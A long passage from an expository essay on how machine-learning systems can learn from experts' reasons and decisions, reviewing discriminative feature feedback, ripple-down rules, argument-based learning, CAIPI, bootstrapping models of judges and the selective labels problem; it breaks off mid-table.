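None of these experiments shows how much a reason is worth in general. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on the number of mistakes a learner makes when it is given one precisely defined kind of reason. The learner classifies animals one at a time, and with each prediction it names a similar animal it has already seen. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class and one feature that separates the two animals. For example, if the learner predicts that a seahorse is a mammal, like a horse, the teacher replies that it is a fish and, unlike a horse,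 lives in water.

Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the animals fall into m groups, such as land mammals or bony fish. All members of a group have the same label, and each pair of groups with different labels has at least one feature that separates them. This feature does not have to separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too. The learner does not know the groups, but the teacher's answers must be consistent with them.

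The learner keeps a list of rules and a default answer for animals that fit none of them. In one run on a data set of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features, the default was "amphibian, like a frog". When the learner applied this to a worm, the simulated teacher answered "other: no backbone", so the learner added the rule "no backbone means other". That rule later misclassified a termite, and the teacher answered "insect: six legs", so the learner changed the rule to "no backbone and not six legs means other". After 14 mistakes, the list classified every animal correctly. The teacher picked each distinguishing feature at random, and a person might have chosen better ones.

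The learner makes at most m² mistakes, for the following reasons.

1. Every mistake adds exactly one condition, either by starting a rule or by extending one.
2. A rule always continues to cover the whole group of the animal that started it. A second animal from that group therefore never starts another rule, and there are at most m rules.
3. A rule starts with one condition. Each further condition excludes at least one other group completely, and there are only m − 1 other groups, so no rule has more than m conditions.
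4. With at most m rules of at most m conditions each, there are at most m² conditions, and therefore at most m² mistakes.

The limit does not depend on how many features are available, because the learner uses only those that the teacher names and never searches through the rest. It would be the same even if a database held a million facts about each animal.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, give an extreme example of how much reasons can help a learner. Each case is an endless list of yes-or-no features, and one hidden feature determines the label. A learner that receives reasons answers "no" until its first mistake. The teacher then names the hidden feature, and the learner makes no more mistakes. Without reasons, infinitely many features still fit after any number of cases, and someone who picks the hardest cases can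 make the learner wrong every time. The advantage is smaller with a finite list. With 1,024 features, a learner given only labels can halve the candidates at each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes instead of one.

These results assume a teacher who never errs. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow for k exceptions, such as a platypus that fits none of the usual rules for mammals. Giving every exception its own group can bring the number of features back into the limit. Their learner instead changes a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature more than s times, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could share that feature. The limit becomes

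(m + k) · ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

With ten groups, five exceptions and s = 1, this bound allows 375 mistakes, compared with 100 for the original learner with a perfect teacher. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) gives a bound that grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of exceptions, k.

Bar Oz and colleagues show that this sensitivity to errors can be unavoidable. If a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, k faulty answers can raise the total to about (k + 1)d in the worst case. With labels alone, each faulty label adds only about one mistake in the long run. So although correct reasons can make learning much faster, wrong ones can make it much slower.

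The teacher also does much of the work of building the model. One NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) was mainly concerned that the method seems to shift all of this work to the user. The learner's rules do consist entirely of features that the teacher supplied, much as in ripple-down rules, an older method in which experts correct a rule-based program case by case.

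The expert cannot give this kind of reason in advance, because it depends on the machine's comparison case. When the expert decides first, they could record a diagnosis and ordinary reasons, then name the separating feature after the machine shows its answer.

### Is a reason worth more than another label?

Experts could use the time they spend giving reasons to label more cases instead. Hind and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which giving reasons along with labels took almost no extra time. But *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), on the codes hospitals assign to diagnoses, describes marking the evidence by hand as slow and expensive. Part of the difference may come from when experts give their reasons. Someone who has just decided still has the reasons in mind, whereas someone explaining an old decision has to reconstruct them. This favours systems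 in which the expert makes an explicit decision and can explain it right away.

Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, directly compared advice with extra labels. They object that earlier tests often used data, such as the altered MNIST images, with an artificial flaw that one simple tip could fix. Their system, LIMEADE, turns a person's advice about part of a case into new training examples. If a user marks the region of a photograph that contains a giraffe, the software finds similar images, labels them as giraffes and retrains the classifier.

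In a test of 20 image classifiers that had each seen only two labelled images, two more labelled images raised accuracy by 8.2 points on average, and advice on two images raised it by 9.3 points. The advice was simulated, partly from outlines that people had drawn around the objects. For motorcycles, advice raised accuracy by 16.0 points and labels raised it by 9.4, but for scissors advice did worse than labels. When the classifiers had already seen ten images, advice brought no significant improvement over labels.

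Lee and colleagues also added LIMEADE to a website that recommends research papers. All 21 users in a study felt more in control when they could mark topics as well as papers, and 17 trusted that version more. But when they rated recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the version without topics scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. People may therefore value giving reasons even when the reasons do not improve the results.

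A simulation with records from 30 other feeds was more favourable. Two rated papers plus the marked topics gave a ranking score of 0.899, about the same as the 0.901 for five rated papers without topics. However, users had marked 4.4 topics per feed on average, so the topics saved three ratings but took about four other clicks.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People may also be wrong about their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe what influenced them and give a plausible explanation instead. In one of their experiments, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

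The damage depends on how the machine uses the reason. TED learns to predict whatever the expert said, so if loan officers reject applicants because of their accent but write "insufficient salary", TED will learn to output "insufficient salary" too. The other methods depend less on experts knowing why they decided as they did. Marking a grey patch as irrelevant is a claim about handwriting, and "a seahorse lives in water and a horse does not" is a claim about animals, so anyone can check them without knowing what the expert was thinking. A form that asks "which finding separates this patient from that one?" may therefore collect more reliable training data than one that asks "why did you decide this?"

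### Do reasons help language models?

Language models can read reasons as ordinary text, without a list of concepts or a special penalty. But results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to train smaller language models on human reasons and finds that only some improved. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares several ways of training on written reasons, only one of which consistently beat training on labels alone.

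The source of the reasons matters too. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) includes a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations written by people raised accuracy by about 29 points over no explanations, and those by GPT-4o raised it by 17 to 19 points. Such large gains call for caution, because an explanation can give away the answer if the classifier reads it along with the sentences.

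Prompts can also include reasons in their worked examples. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), a single example with a human explanation worked better than one with an automatic explanation. But automatic explanations made it practical to include five examples, which worked best. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), explanations did not help GPT-5.4 recognize gratitude in texts. The better of two prompts scored 0.93 out of 1 with examples alone and 0.91 with explanations added.

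The medical results look stronger. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that reasoning from human-written scientific texts improved the training of models that interpret medical images, in experiments on 14 benchmarks. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) trained three open medical models on about 13,000 published case reports with the clinicians' reasoning. After training, the models' diagnostic accuracy was 29% higher on average, and they reproduced a 41% larger share of the clinicians' reasons. However, the models had also seen about 13,000 more diagnoses, so comparing them with their earlier versions cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the extra cases.

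Clinicians usually write a case report after they know the diagnosis, so the reasoning in it leads to the right answer. Explicit decisions also include reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. If someone later adds the correct diagnosis, the faulty reasoning can show where experts tend to go wrong.

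## Which cases should the expert be asked to decide and explain?

Explaining every decision takes an expert too long, so many systems ask about a few cases and leave the rest to the machine. The usual rule in active learning, uncertainty sampling, picks the unlabelled case for which the classifier's prediction is least certain.

Suppose a classifier that knows only flu and colds has scored four patients whom no doctor has diagnosed yet. The numbers are invented.

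| Patient | Confidence in flu | Confidence in a cold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.92 |

With two labels, the least certain case is the one with confidence closest to 0.5, so the software asks about patient C. With three or more labels, it can instead choose the case with the smallest gap between the two highest confidences. It would then ask about a patient with confidences of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12 before one with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

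### Why the most uncertain case may teach little

The doctor may be as uncertain about patient C as the classifier is. If C has a temperature of 100.6 °F, which fits both illnesses, and no other symptom that helps tell them apart, the doctor's diagnosis is close to a guess and the doctor will have only weak reasons to give for it.

Suppose patient D has flu after all. The classifier has missed something that a doctor could probably name, so an explanation for D would correct the classifier more than an explanation for C would. Možina (2009), in *Argument Based Machine Learning*, therefore prefers to ask for reasons where the classifier's error is largest. This requires knowing the right labels beforehand, so it suits archives in which experts have recorded their decisions but not their reasons.

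Without labels, uncertainty sampling will not find patient D, because the classifier is confident about D. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) simulated this problem with 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. The classifier started with five labelled points, so it had seen only a few of the red clusters and treated the others as blue. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing points at the edges of the clusters already found. An expert answering these queries would have seen the classifier improve and might have concluded that it worked everywhere.

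Popordanoska and colleagues let the expert choose the cases instead. Their software summarizes the classifier's behaviour as ten groups of cases, and the expert looks for a group with the wrong label and supplies a case from it. This uncovered red clusters that uncertainty sampling had missed. But the expert was simulated and always picked a case that the classifier had got wrong, which a real expert could not do as reliably.

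Choosing the case with the largest error also has a weakness, because that case may be so unusual that its explanation helps with no other. Možina suggested grouping the badly predicted cases and asking about one from a large group, but had not found a dependable way to do it.

### Ripple-down rules

With ripple-down rules, the expert explains a case when the program gets it wrong in daily use. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* summarizes the argument for this method from a 1990 paper he wrote with R. Jansen. They argued that experts cannot explain how they reach a conclusion, but instead justify it in a way that fits a particular context. A program should therefore collect knowledge case by case and apply each piece only in the context where the expert gave it.

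Suppose a doctor added the rule "a temperature above 101 °F means flu" for a patient with a temperature of 101.8 °F and a strong headache, and the program stored that patient with the rule. A correction then works as follows.

1. A new patient has a temperature of 101.4 °F and no headache. The program applies the rule and outputs "flu".
2. The doctor rejects this and enters "cold".
3. The program shows the new patient next to the stored one and lists the differences.
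4. The doctor selects "no headache" as the feature that separates them.
5. The program adds an exception to the old rule, "but no headache means a cold", and stores the new patient with it.

In step 4, the doctor gives the same kind of answer as the teacher who separates a seahorse from a horse in discriminative feature feedback. The exception affects only patients who meet the old rule's condition, and the stored patient keeps the diagnosis of flu. The doctor does not need to know the other rules, so a correction takes no more work in a large system than in a small one. However, the comparison protects only stored patients. If the program had correctly diagnosed flu in another patient with a high temperature and no headache, it would not have stored that patient, and the exception would now change the diagnosis to a cold.

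Pathology laboratories use the method to add comments to test results for the doctors who ordered them. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, a program that wrote such comments at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but 200 of them after the program entered routine use. The company Pacific Knowledge Systems later brought the method to more than 90 sites, whose staff have built over 800 sets of rules. One set grew to 3,000 rules in eight years. Adding rules to it took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The median time per rule is a minute or two, because a pathologist who objects to a comment has already noticed what is wrong with it.

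Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) covers 7.5 million reports that 12 laboratories processed in 2011. The laboratories released 85.4% of them without a manual check. This figure comes from the vendor and measures the checking saved, not how often the comments were right.

The pathologist still checks reports with patterns that the program does not recognize, or that the person who wrote a rule wanted someone to see. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues studied a program that automatically warns of such cases when any value lies outside the range seen in earlier cases that followed the same rules. The warning selects unfamiliar cases, even when a rule fits them.

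In ripple-down rules the machine goes first, and the pathologist reacts to its finished comment. In an expert-first version, the doctor would enter a diagnosis before seeing the program's, and would see the comparison in step 3 only if the two diagnoses differed.

### Argument-based machine learning

Argument-based machine learning starts with cases that experts have already decided, and experts are asked to explain only those where learning fails. *Argument based machine learning* (Možina, Žabkar and Bratko, 2007) proposed attaching an expert's reasons to some of the training cases and requiring the learned rules to use them. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) added counterexamples. The full procedure has five steps.

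1. The software learns rules from the labelled cases.
2. It tests each case on rules learned without that case and selects the one with the largest average error.
3. The expert explains why this case has its label. If the explanation mentions something that the data lack, the researchers add it as a new feature.
4. The software learns again, and at least one rule for this case must now contain the expert's reason. It then looks for a counterexample, a case with a different label that the new rules predict less well because of that reason.
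5. The expert explains how the two cases differ, and the software adds the answer to the reason. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until no counterexample turns up, and the software returns to step 1.

Možina and colleagues tried this on the "bad bishop", a chess term for a bishop hemmed in by its own pawns. Strong players recognize a bad bishop but find the term hard to define. Two such players, both co-authors of the paper, judged the bishop in 200 positions, half for training and half for testing. The features came from a chess program.

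The first rules were right in 72% of the test positions. The software then selected a bishop that the players had judged "not bad" but the rules had not classified that way. The players explained that pawns hardly restricted its movement, so the researchers added a feature for that. The software then showed the players a bad bishop that could move just as freely. The players explained that in this position more pawns stood on squares of the bishop's colour, some of them in the centre. The reason became "high mobility and few badly placed pawns", and the new rule covered 39 training positions without an error. After eight rounds, seven arguments and five new features, accuracy on the test positions reached 95%.

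The new features account for part of that gain, since other learning methods also improved with them, though not as much. The researchers could not turn some of the players' knowledge into features. For example, the players justified their judgment of one bishop by saying that it threatened the king together with the queen. The researchers could not express this as a feature, so the software had to offer a different counterexample.

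Looking for the largest errors also turns up mistakes in the data. When Možina applied the method to a collection of 101 animals, one selected case was a sea snake recorded as not breathing. An expert should correct such a record instead of arguing for it. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes that when the software flags a label as doubtful, the expert can defend it in much the same way, by naming a property that separates the case from a similar one.

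Wrong reasons seem to do little harm. When Možina gave the software random arguments, its accuracy did not fall. But in discriminative feature feedback, a few faulty answers can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case. The difference may be that an argument given to Možina's software constrains only the rules for its own case, so the software can still learn everything else from the data.

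### CAIPI

A classifier can also output the right label for a bad reason, such as when it diagnoses flu from the clinic instead of the temperature. Neither of the previous designs would select that case for the expert, because both target wrong answers. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a method that lets the expert correct the classifier's reasons as well as its labels.

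1. The software selects a case without a label, typically the most uncertain one.
2. It shows the expert the classifier's label and the features that influenced it most. To find these features, a program called LIME varies the case many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers.
3. If the label is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant feature, the expert marks that feature.
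4. For each marked feature, the software makes copies of the case with the same label and a different value for that feature.
5. The classifier trains on the original case and the copies.

If the doctor marked the clinic as irrelevant for a flu patient from the north clinic, the software would add a copy of that patient with only the clinic changed to south. Enough such copies make the clinic useless for predicting the diagnosis. The penalty that Ross and colleagues put on marked features requires access to a network's gradients, but adding copies works with any classifier. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) allows either method.

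Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with misleading grey patches, like those Ross and colleagues had added to handwritten digits. The network scored 48% without corrections and 82% with one corrected copy per training image. With more copies, it scored slightly above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. But a simulated annotator corrected every training image without error, so the test shows how much corrections can help but not whether CAIPI selects the right cases to correct.

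Uncertainty sampling may miss the cases in which a doctor could catch a classifier relying on a bad reason. A classifier that relies on the clinic, for example, will often be most confident where the clinic and the diagnosis go together, so uncertainty sampling passes over those cases.

People tend to notice when a reason they are shown is bad. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same five rounds of a classifier's training in three versions. Without explanations, six students believed that the classifier had learned the correct rule. Eleven believed this when the explanations came to match the rule, and two when the explanations did not.

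CAIPI also shows its label and reasons before the expert answers. If the doctor marked the relevant features first, the classifier's reasons could not influence those marks, and the software could look for cases where the classifier used different features.

### Choosing which parts of a case to judge

An expert may need to judge only part of a long case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and the rigour of its evidence. The researchers then asked which aspects a human reviewer should also judge to help predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

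Choosing the aspects on which the model and the reviewer will disagree most can fail, and these invented scores show why.

| Aspect and judge | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, reviewer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Clarity, model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Evidence, reviewer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Evidence, model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model's clarity score is always exactly 0.3 higher than the reviewer's, so the reviewer's score can be calculated without asking. Their evidence scores differ less, by at most 0.2, but the model's evidence score doesn't help distinguish weak papers from strong ones.

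Tan and colleagues therefore look at the part of the reviewer's judgement that the model's scores cannot predict. If rⱼ is that part for aspect j, and βⱼ is its effect on the final score, then in the simplest case

value of asking about aspect j = βⱼ² · Var(rⱼ)

The variance Var(rⱼ) measures how much the unpredictable part differs from paper to paper. It is zero for clarity in the table. An aspect also has no value if it does not affect the final score, even if the reviewer's judgement of it is unpredictable.

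Predictions from GPT-5-mini's scores alone missed the reviewers' average by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481, and the model's scores plus human judgements on the three best aspects reduced it to 0.475. When humans could judge only two aspects, choosing those with the greatest predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than this rule did. Choosing by effect alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons.

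When the rule had to choose three aspects, it picked evidence, originality and significance for every paper. A fixed list would have done as well, so the study does not support tailoring the questions to each case. The rule never picked ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mention it. Tan and colleagues recommend that institutions decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge.

A language model extracted this study's human judgements from old reviews, so no reviewer answered any questions. The researchers then predicted the scores in those same reviews, which makes the task easier. In a stricter test, they used the judgements from one review to predict the other reviewers' scores. Two aspects then closed 86% to 94% of the gap between the model's scores alone and the full set of judgements, compared with 92% to 96% in the easier test. The selection therefore seems to work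 for predicting reviewers' scores, but agreeing with past reviewers is not the same as judging papers well.

### What the questions cost the expert

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that crowd workers charge 1.2 cents to label an image and about 3.6 cents to explain the label by marking the important region. Marking reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of three to ten. If each image needs both a label and a mark, it costs about 4.8 cents, four times the price of a label alone, so marking saves money only when it reduces the number of examples more than fourfold. Physicians cost far more than crowd workers, and the ratio between the prices of the two tasks may differ for them.

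A system can consider such costs when choosing which question to ask. *Beyond Labels* (2026) does this for questions that ask people to rank several items or pick one, and reports that it saved time when people judged the sentiment of words. It assumes that earlier questions do not affect later answers, which may not hold when people get tired. Hard cases are probably more tiring than easy ones, so an expert who sees only hard cases may give worse reasons as the day goes on.

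Sometimes the expert can edit a rule instead of deciding more cases. If a bank lowers its minimum age for a loan from 30 to 26, a classifier would need many new examples to learn the change. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) lets the user edit the age in the rule that explains the classifier's decision, and the software applies the edit immediately, without retraining.

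Selecting hard cases also changes what the expert practises. When a program sends out 85% of reports unchecked, the pathologists work mainly on the other 15%. Concentrating on hard cases may be good training. *Automated Feedback Generation* describes software that uses the argument-based procedure to teach students about financial statements by having them argue about selected cases and counterexamples. But a doctor who sees only puzzling patients gets less practice at recognizing ordinary ones and may come to overestimate how common rare illnesses are.

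The machine's training data change in the same way. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 100 hard cases wrong, and 18 of 900 routine ones. Its overall error rate is 5.8%, but an expert who sees only the hard cases will find it wrong 40% of the time and will never correct the 18 routine errors. If half of the hard cases are flu but only a tenth of all patients have it, a classifier trained only on the hard cases will also diagnose flu too often.

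Adding random cases helps with both problems. If the expert also decides 90 of the 900 routine cases, chosen at random, about two of them will reveal an error. Counting each of the 90 cases ten times restores the right proportions, both for training and for estimating the error rate, although an estimate based on two errors is rough. The expert then makes 190 decisions instead of 100. Tan and colleagues recommend such random audits, with a person judging every aspect of some cases, and BRIDGET also returns some randomly chosen records to the user.

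Random cases are also useful when the expert decides first. If the software asks only when the classifier is unsure, the doctor can infer from the request that the case is difficult before looking at the patient. If the queue also includes routine cases that aren't marked as such, the doctor has to judge the difficulty of each case unaided.

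## Can a machine trained on the expert's decisions correct the expert?

A classifier trained only on one doctor's diagnoses learns about flu only from that doctor. If it outputs "cold" for a patient whom the doctor has just diagnosed with flu, the doctor may fairly ask why its answer should count. The problem is clearest in Holani and colleagues' work on predicting delivery routes. They scored each predicted route by its closeness to the driver's own, so a route better than the driver's would have counted as an error.

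A classifier trained on a doctor's decisions can catch some of the doctor's mistakes, because people do not apply their own rules consistently. It needs information from another source to correct a mistake that the doctor makes every time.

### Removing random error

Suppose four patients have identical findings, and a doctor who sees them on different days puts their chances of flu at 60%, 80%, 65% and 75%. The differences come from tiredness or distraction. A model that minimizes its squared error on these estimates gives all four patients the average, 70%. If 70% of such patients do have flu, the model is exactly right, although each estimate it learned from was 5 or 10 points off.

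Lewis Goldberg (not the Goldberg of the seven-step dialogue) tested this idea on 29 clinical psychologists in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). The psychologists rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients were, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to each psychologist's ratings. He did not use the hospital diagnoses to fit the models, yet 25 of the 29 models matched those diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did.

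The average gain was small. The correlation with the hospital diagnoses averaged 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The gain also held for patients the models had not learned from. When Goldberg built each model from about 123 patients and tested it on the other 738, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist in 79% of the comparisons.

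An equation from the 1960s shows where the gain comes from:

accuracy of the judge = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the model = G · Rₑ

Here Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that fits them best. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the truth, and G measures how closely the two weighted sums agree. C measures whether the part of the judgement that no weighted sum captures is related to the truth.

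For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Relative to that figure, inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by 0.07, and insight beyond the weighted sum raised it by about 0.05. The model is more accurate than the psychologist because it removes both effects, and the loss from inconsistency was larger than the gain from insight.

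Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists reverses the result. The averaged ratings reached 0.35, and a model of them reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove, but it still left out the psychologists' insight.

Psychologists call this kind of model a bootstrapping model. In the working paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers (the published version, from 2008, counts 249 tasks). About four in five of the tasks came from laboratories. The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of their models was 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the judges had less expertise, and when the experimenters supplied the features instead of leaving the judges to work them out. Both findings suggest a smaller advantage over a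 doctor, who is an expert and has to examine the patient to grade a feature such as chest discomfort. However, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) concluded from a later meta-analysis that the models beat experts as well as novices.

These results do not show that the models capture an expert's wisdom. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights do better than judges, as long as each feature counts in the right direction. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that an equally weighted sum of students' test scores, grades and a measure of college selectivity correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding up sensible features the same way every time, whoever supplied the weights.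 The expert would then contribute mainly by knowing which features matter and in which direction.

A more flexible classifier can copy more of the expert's judgement. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses data on clinicians' readings of the same questionnaire and finds that models that allow for the spread of a patient's scores fit the clinicians' judgements better than a weighted sum does. But a classifier flexible enough to fit every training case will also reproduce the expert's mistakes in those cases, which it was supposed to remove.

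When the prediction of a model of this kind differs from the doctor's decision, the doctor learns that they usually decide differently on such findings. The doctor may have made a slip or may have noticed something the recorded features leave out, and the model cannot distinguish between the two.

### Why steady errors survive

Now suppose that only 50% of patients like the four above have flu. The doctor's estimates still average 70%, so the model still outputs 70%. The mean squared error has two parts:

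mean squared error = bias² + variance

The doctor's bias is 20 points and the variance of the four estimates is 62.5, so the doctor's mean squared error is 20² + 62.5 = 462.5. The model's squared error is 400 because it removes the variance but keeps all of the bias. Training it on ten thousand more estimates from the same doctor would not remove that bias.

Training a model on several doctors' decisions removes the habits peculiar to each doctor, but not those they share. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, whom Lewis Goldberg quotes, warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgements will weight that information wrongly too.

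### Learning from outcomes

A laboratory test could show that only half of these patients have flu. A classifier trained on test results instead of the doctor's diagnoses would learn the true figure, so its disagreement would give the doctor new information.

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), software used a large set of intensive-care records to derive 126 rules that predict death in hospital. Each rule picks out a group of patients, and 15 clinicians judged how that group's risk compared with the average. Their judgments mostly agreed with the recorded deaths, but they overestimated the risk of some groups and underestimated the risk of others. The largest disagreements also exposed a wrongly coded variable in the data and a hidden factor that distorted the results. A conflict between an expert's judgment and the recorded outcomes is therefore a reason to check both the judgment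 and the data.

Outcomes can mislead even when the records are accurate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes also depend on chance. If a doctor sends home a patient with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious illness, and the patient turns out to have it, the decision may still have been right. One case proves little, but the average over thousands of similar cases can show that a doctor's risk estimates are too high or too low.

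The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one to predict. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies hotlines for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and existing software predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home to help them decide. But some children at risk need help that does not involve removal. A call worker who sends a social worker to such a family is right, even though the case is labelled low risk in the software's training data.

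### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Often an outcome is recorded only because the expert made a particular decision. For example, a doctor may order flu tests only for patients with a high temperature. The clinic then has no results for the other patients, so its records can't be used to check whether the doctor overlooks flu without fever. Recording the untested patients as "no flu" makes the problem worse, because the classifier then learns whom the doctor tests, and its users take its output as a prediction of who is ill.

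Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Their standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. Software meant to correct judges who detain too many people therefore lacks outcomes for the people they detained.

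The released defendants are a poor substitute for the detained ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the judge may have seen something that isn't in the records. Of two defendants with the same criminal record, the judge might release the one whose employer came to court to speak for them. If that defendant then stays out of trouble, that is weak evidence that the other would have done the same.

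*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have regained consciousness, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because something else, such as organ failure, cut the treatment short. Earlier work often counted such deaths as failures to recover. A classifier trained that way largely learns to predict when physicians stopped treatment. If physicians then stop treatment because the classifier predicts that a patient won't recover, the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction.

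For the patients whose outcomes were unknown, Shen and colleagues used estimates from three to five experts of each patient's chances if treatment had continued. Several models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave quite different probabilities for the others, so a test on known outcomes alone cannot show which model to trust. Training their own model to match the experts' estimates more closely generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Because the estimates are expert judgements, they also cannot correct a pessimism that the experts share.

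Better remedies exist where the decision is less grave. A clinic can test a random sample of the patients whom the doctor would not have tested. Courts cannot release defendants at random, but judges differ in strictness, and Shen and colleagues cite a 2017 method that uses these differences. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain, so their outcomes are on record. The method fails for any group that every judge detains.

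Missing outcomes also make it hard for the expert to judge the machine. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, is a mathematical study of a person who supervises a machine's recommendations, for example on whether to perform a biopsy. If the doctor overrules a recommended biopsy, there is no tissue sample to show who was right. It shows that under some conditions the supervisor never determines whether the machine is better and keeps overruling it from time to time. Under other conditions, the supervisor may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better.

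### Learning from other experts

When outcomes are missing, other experts' decisions can still reveal one expert's habits. If most doctors in a region diagnose a cold where one doctor diagnoses flu, a classifier trained on all their decisions will predict a cold. But records usually contain only one expert's decision per case, so there is no second opinion to compare it with.

De-Arteaga and colleagues infer the agreement from a model trained to predict the decisions of all the call workers together. They use influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction depends on particular training cases, to see whose past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model makes a prediction with high confidence and many workers' decisions influenced it, instead of just one or two workers' decisions, they assume that the workers would agree. The final classifier learns from the workers' decisions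 in those cases and from the recorded outcomes in the rest. This significantly improved precision, the share of flagged cases that deserve a flag, for risks that the removal records had missed.

The method also helps when outcomes are missing because every expert makes the same decision, where statistical corrections fail. But it assumes that agreement is a sign of correctness. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. If they do share one, the classifier would learn it with particular confidence.

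Experts also differ in accuracy, and a majority can outvote the best of them. *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2025) estimates each expert's accuracy from many past decisions and a few cases with known answers. The method works when no two experts have judged the same case. In tests on real workers' decisions and on partly simulated data, it gave better estimates than the existing alternatives.

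A simple calculation shows what such estimates are worth. Suppose flu and a cold are equally common, and three doctors err independently. Doctor A is right 90% of the time, and doctors B and C 60% of the time. If A diagnoses flu and the other two a cold, the odds in favour of flu are

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 : 0.036 = 4 : 1

The minority diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right. A classifier that counted votes would have learned "cold" and contradicted the best doctor's correct decision.

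### Separate and shared errors

That calculation assumed that errors were independent, and a second opinion loses its value if they aren't. Suppose a doctor and a machine each diagnose the same 100 patients, choosing between flu and a cold, and each makes 10 errors. The fewer patients they both misdiagnose, the more the machine can help.

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Doctor's errors exposed | Errors hidden by agreement |
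|---|---|---|---|
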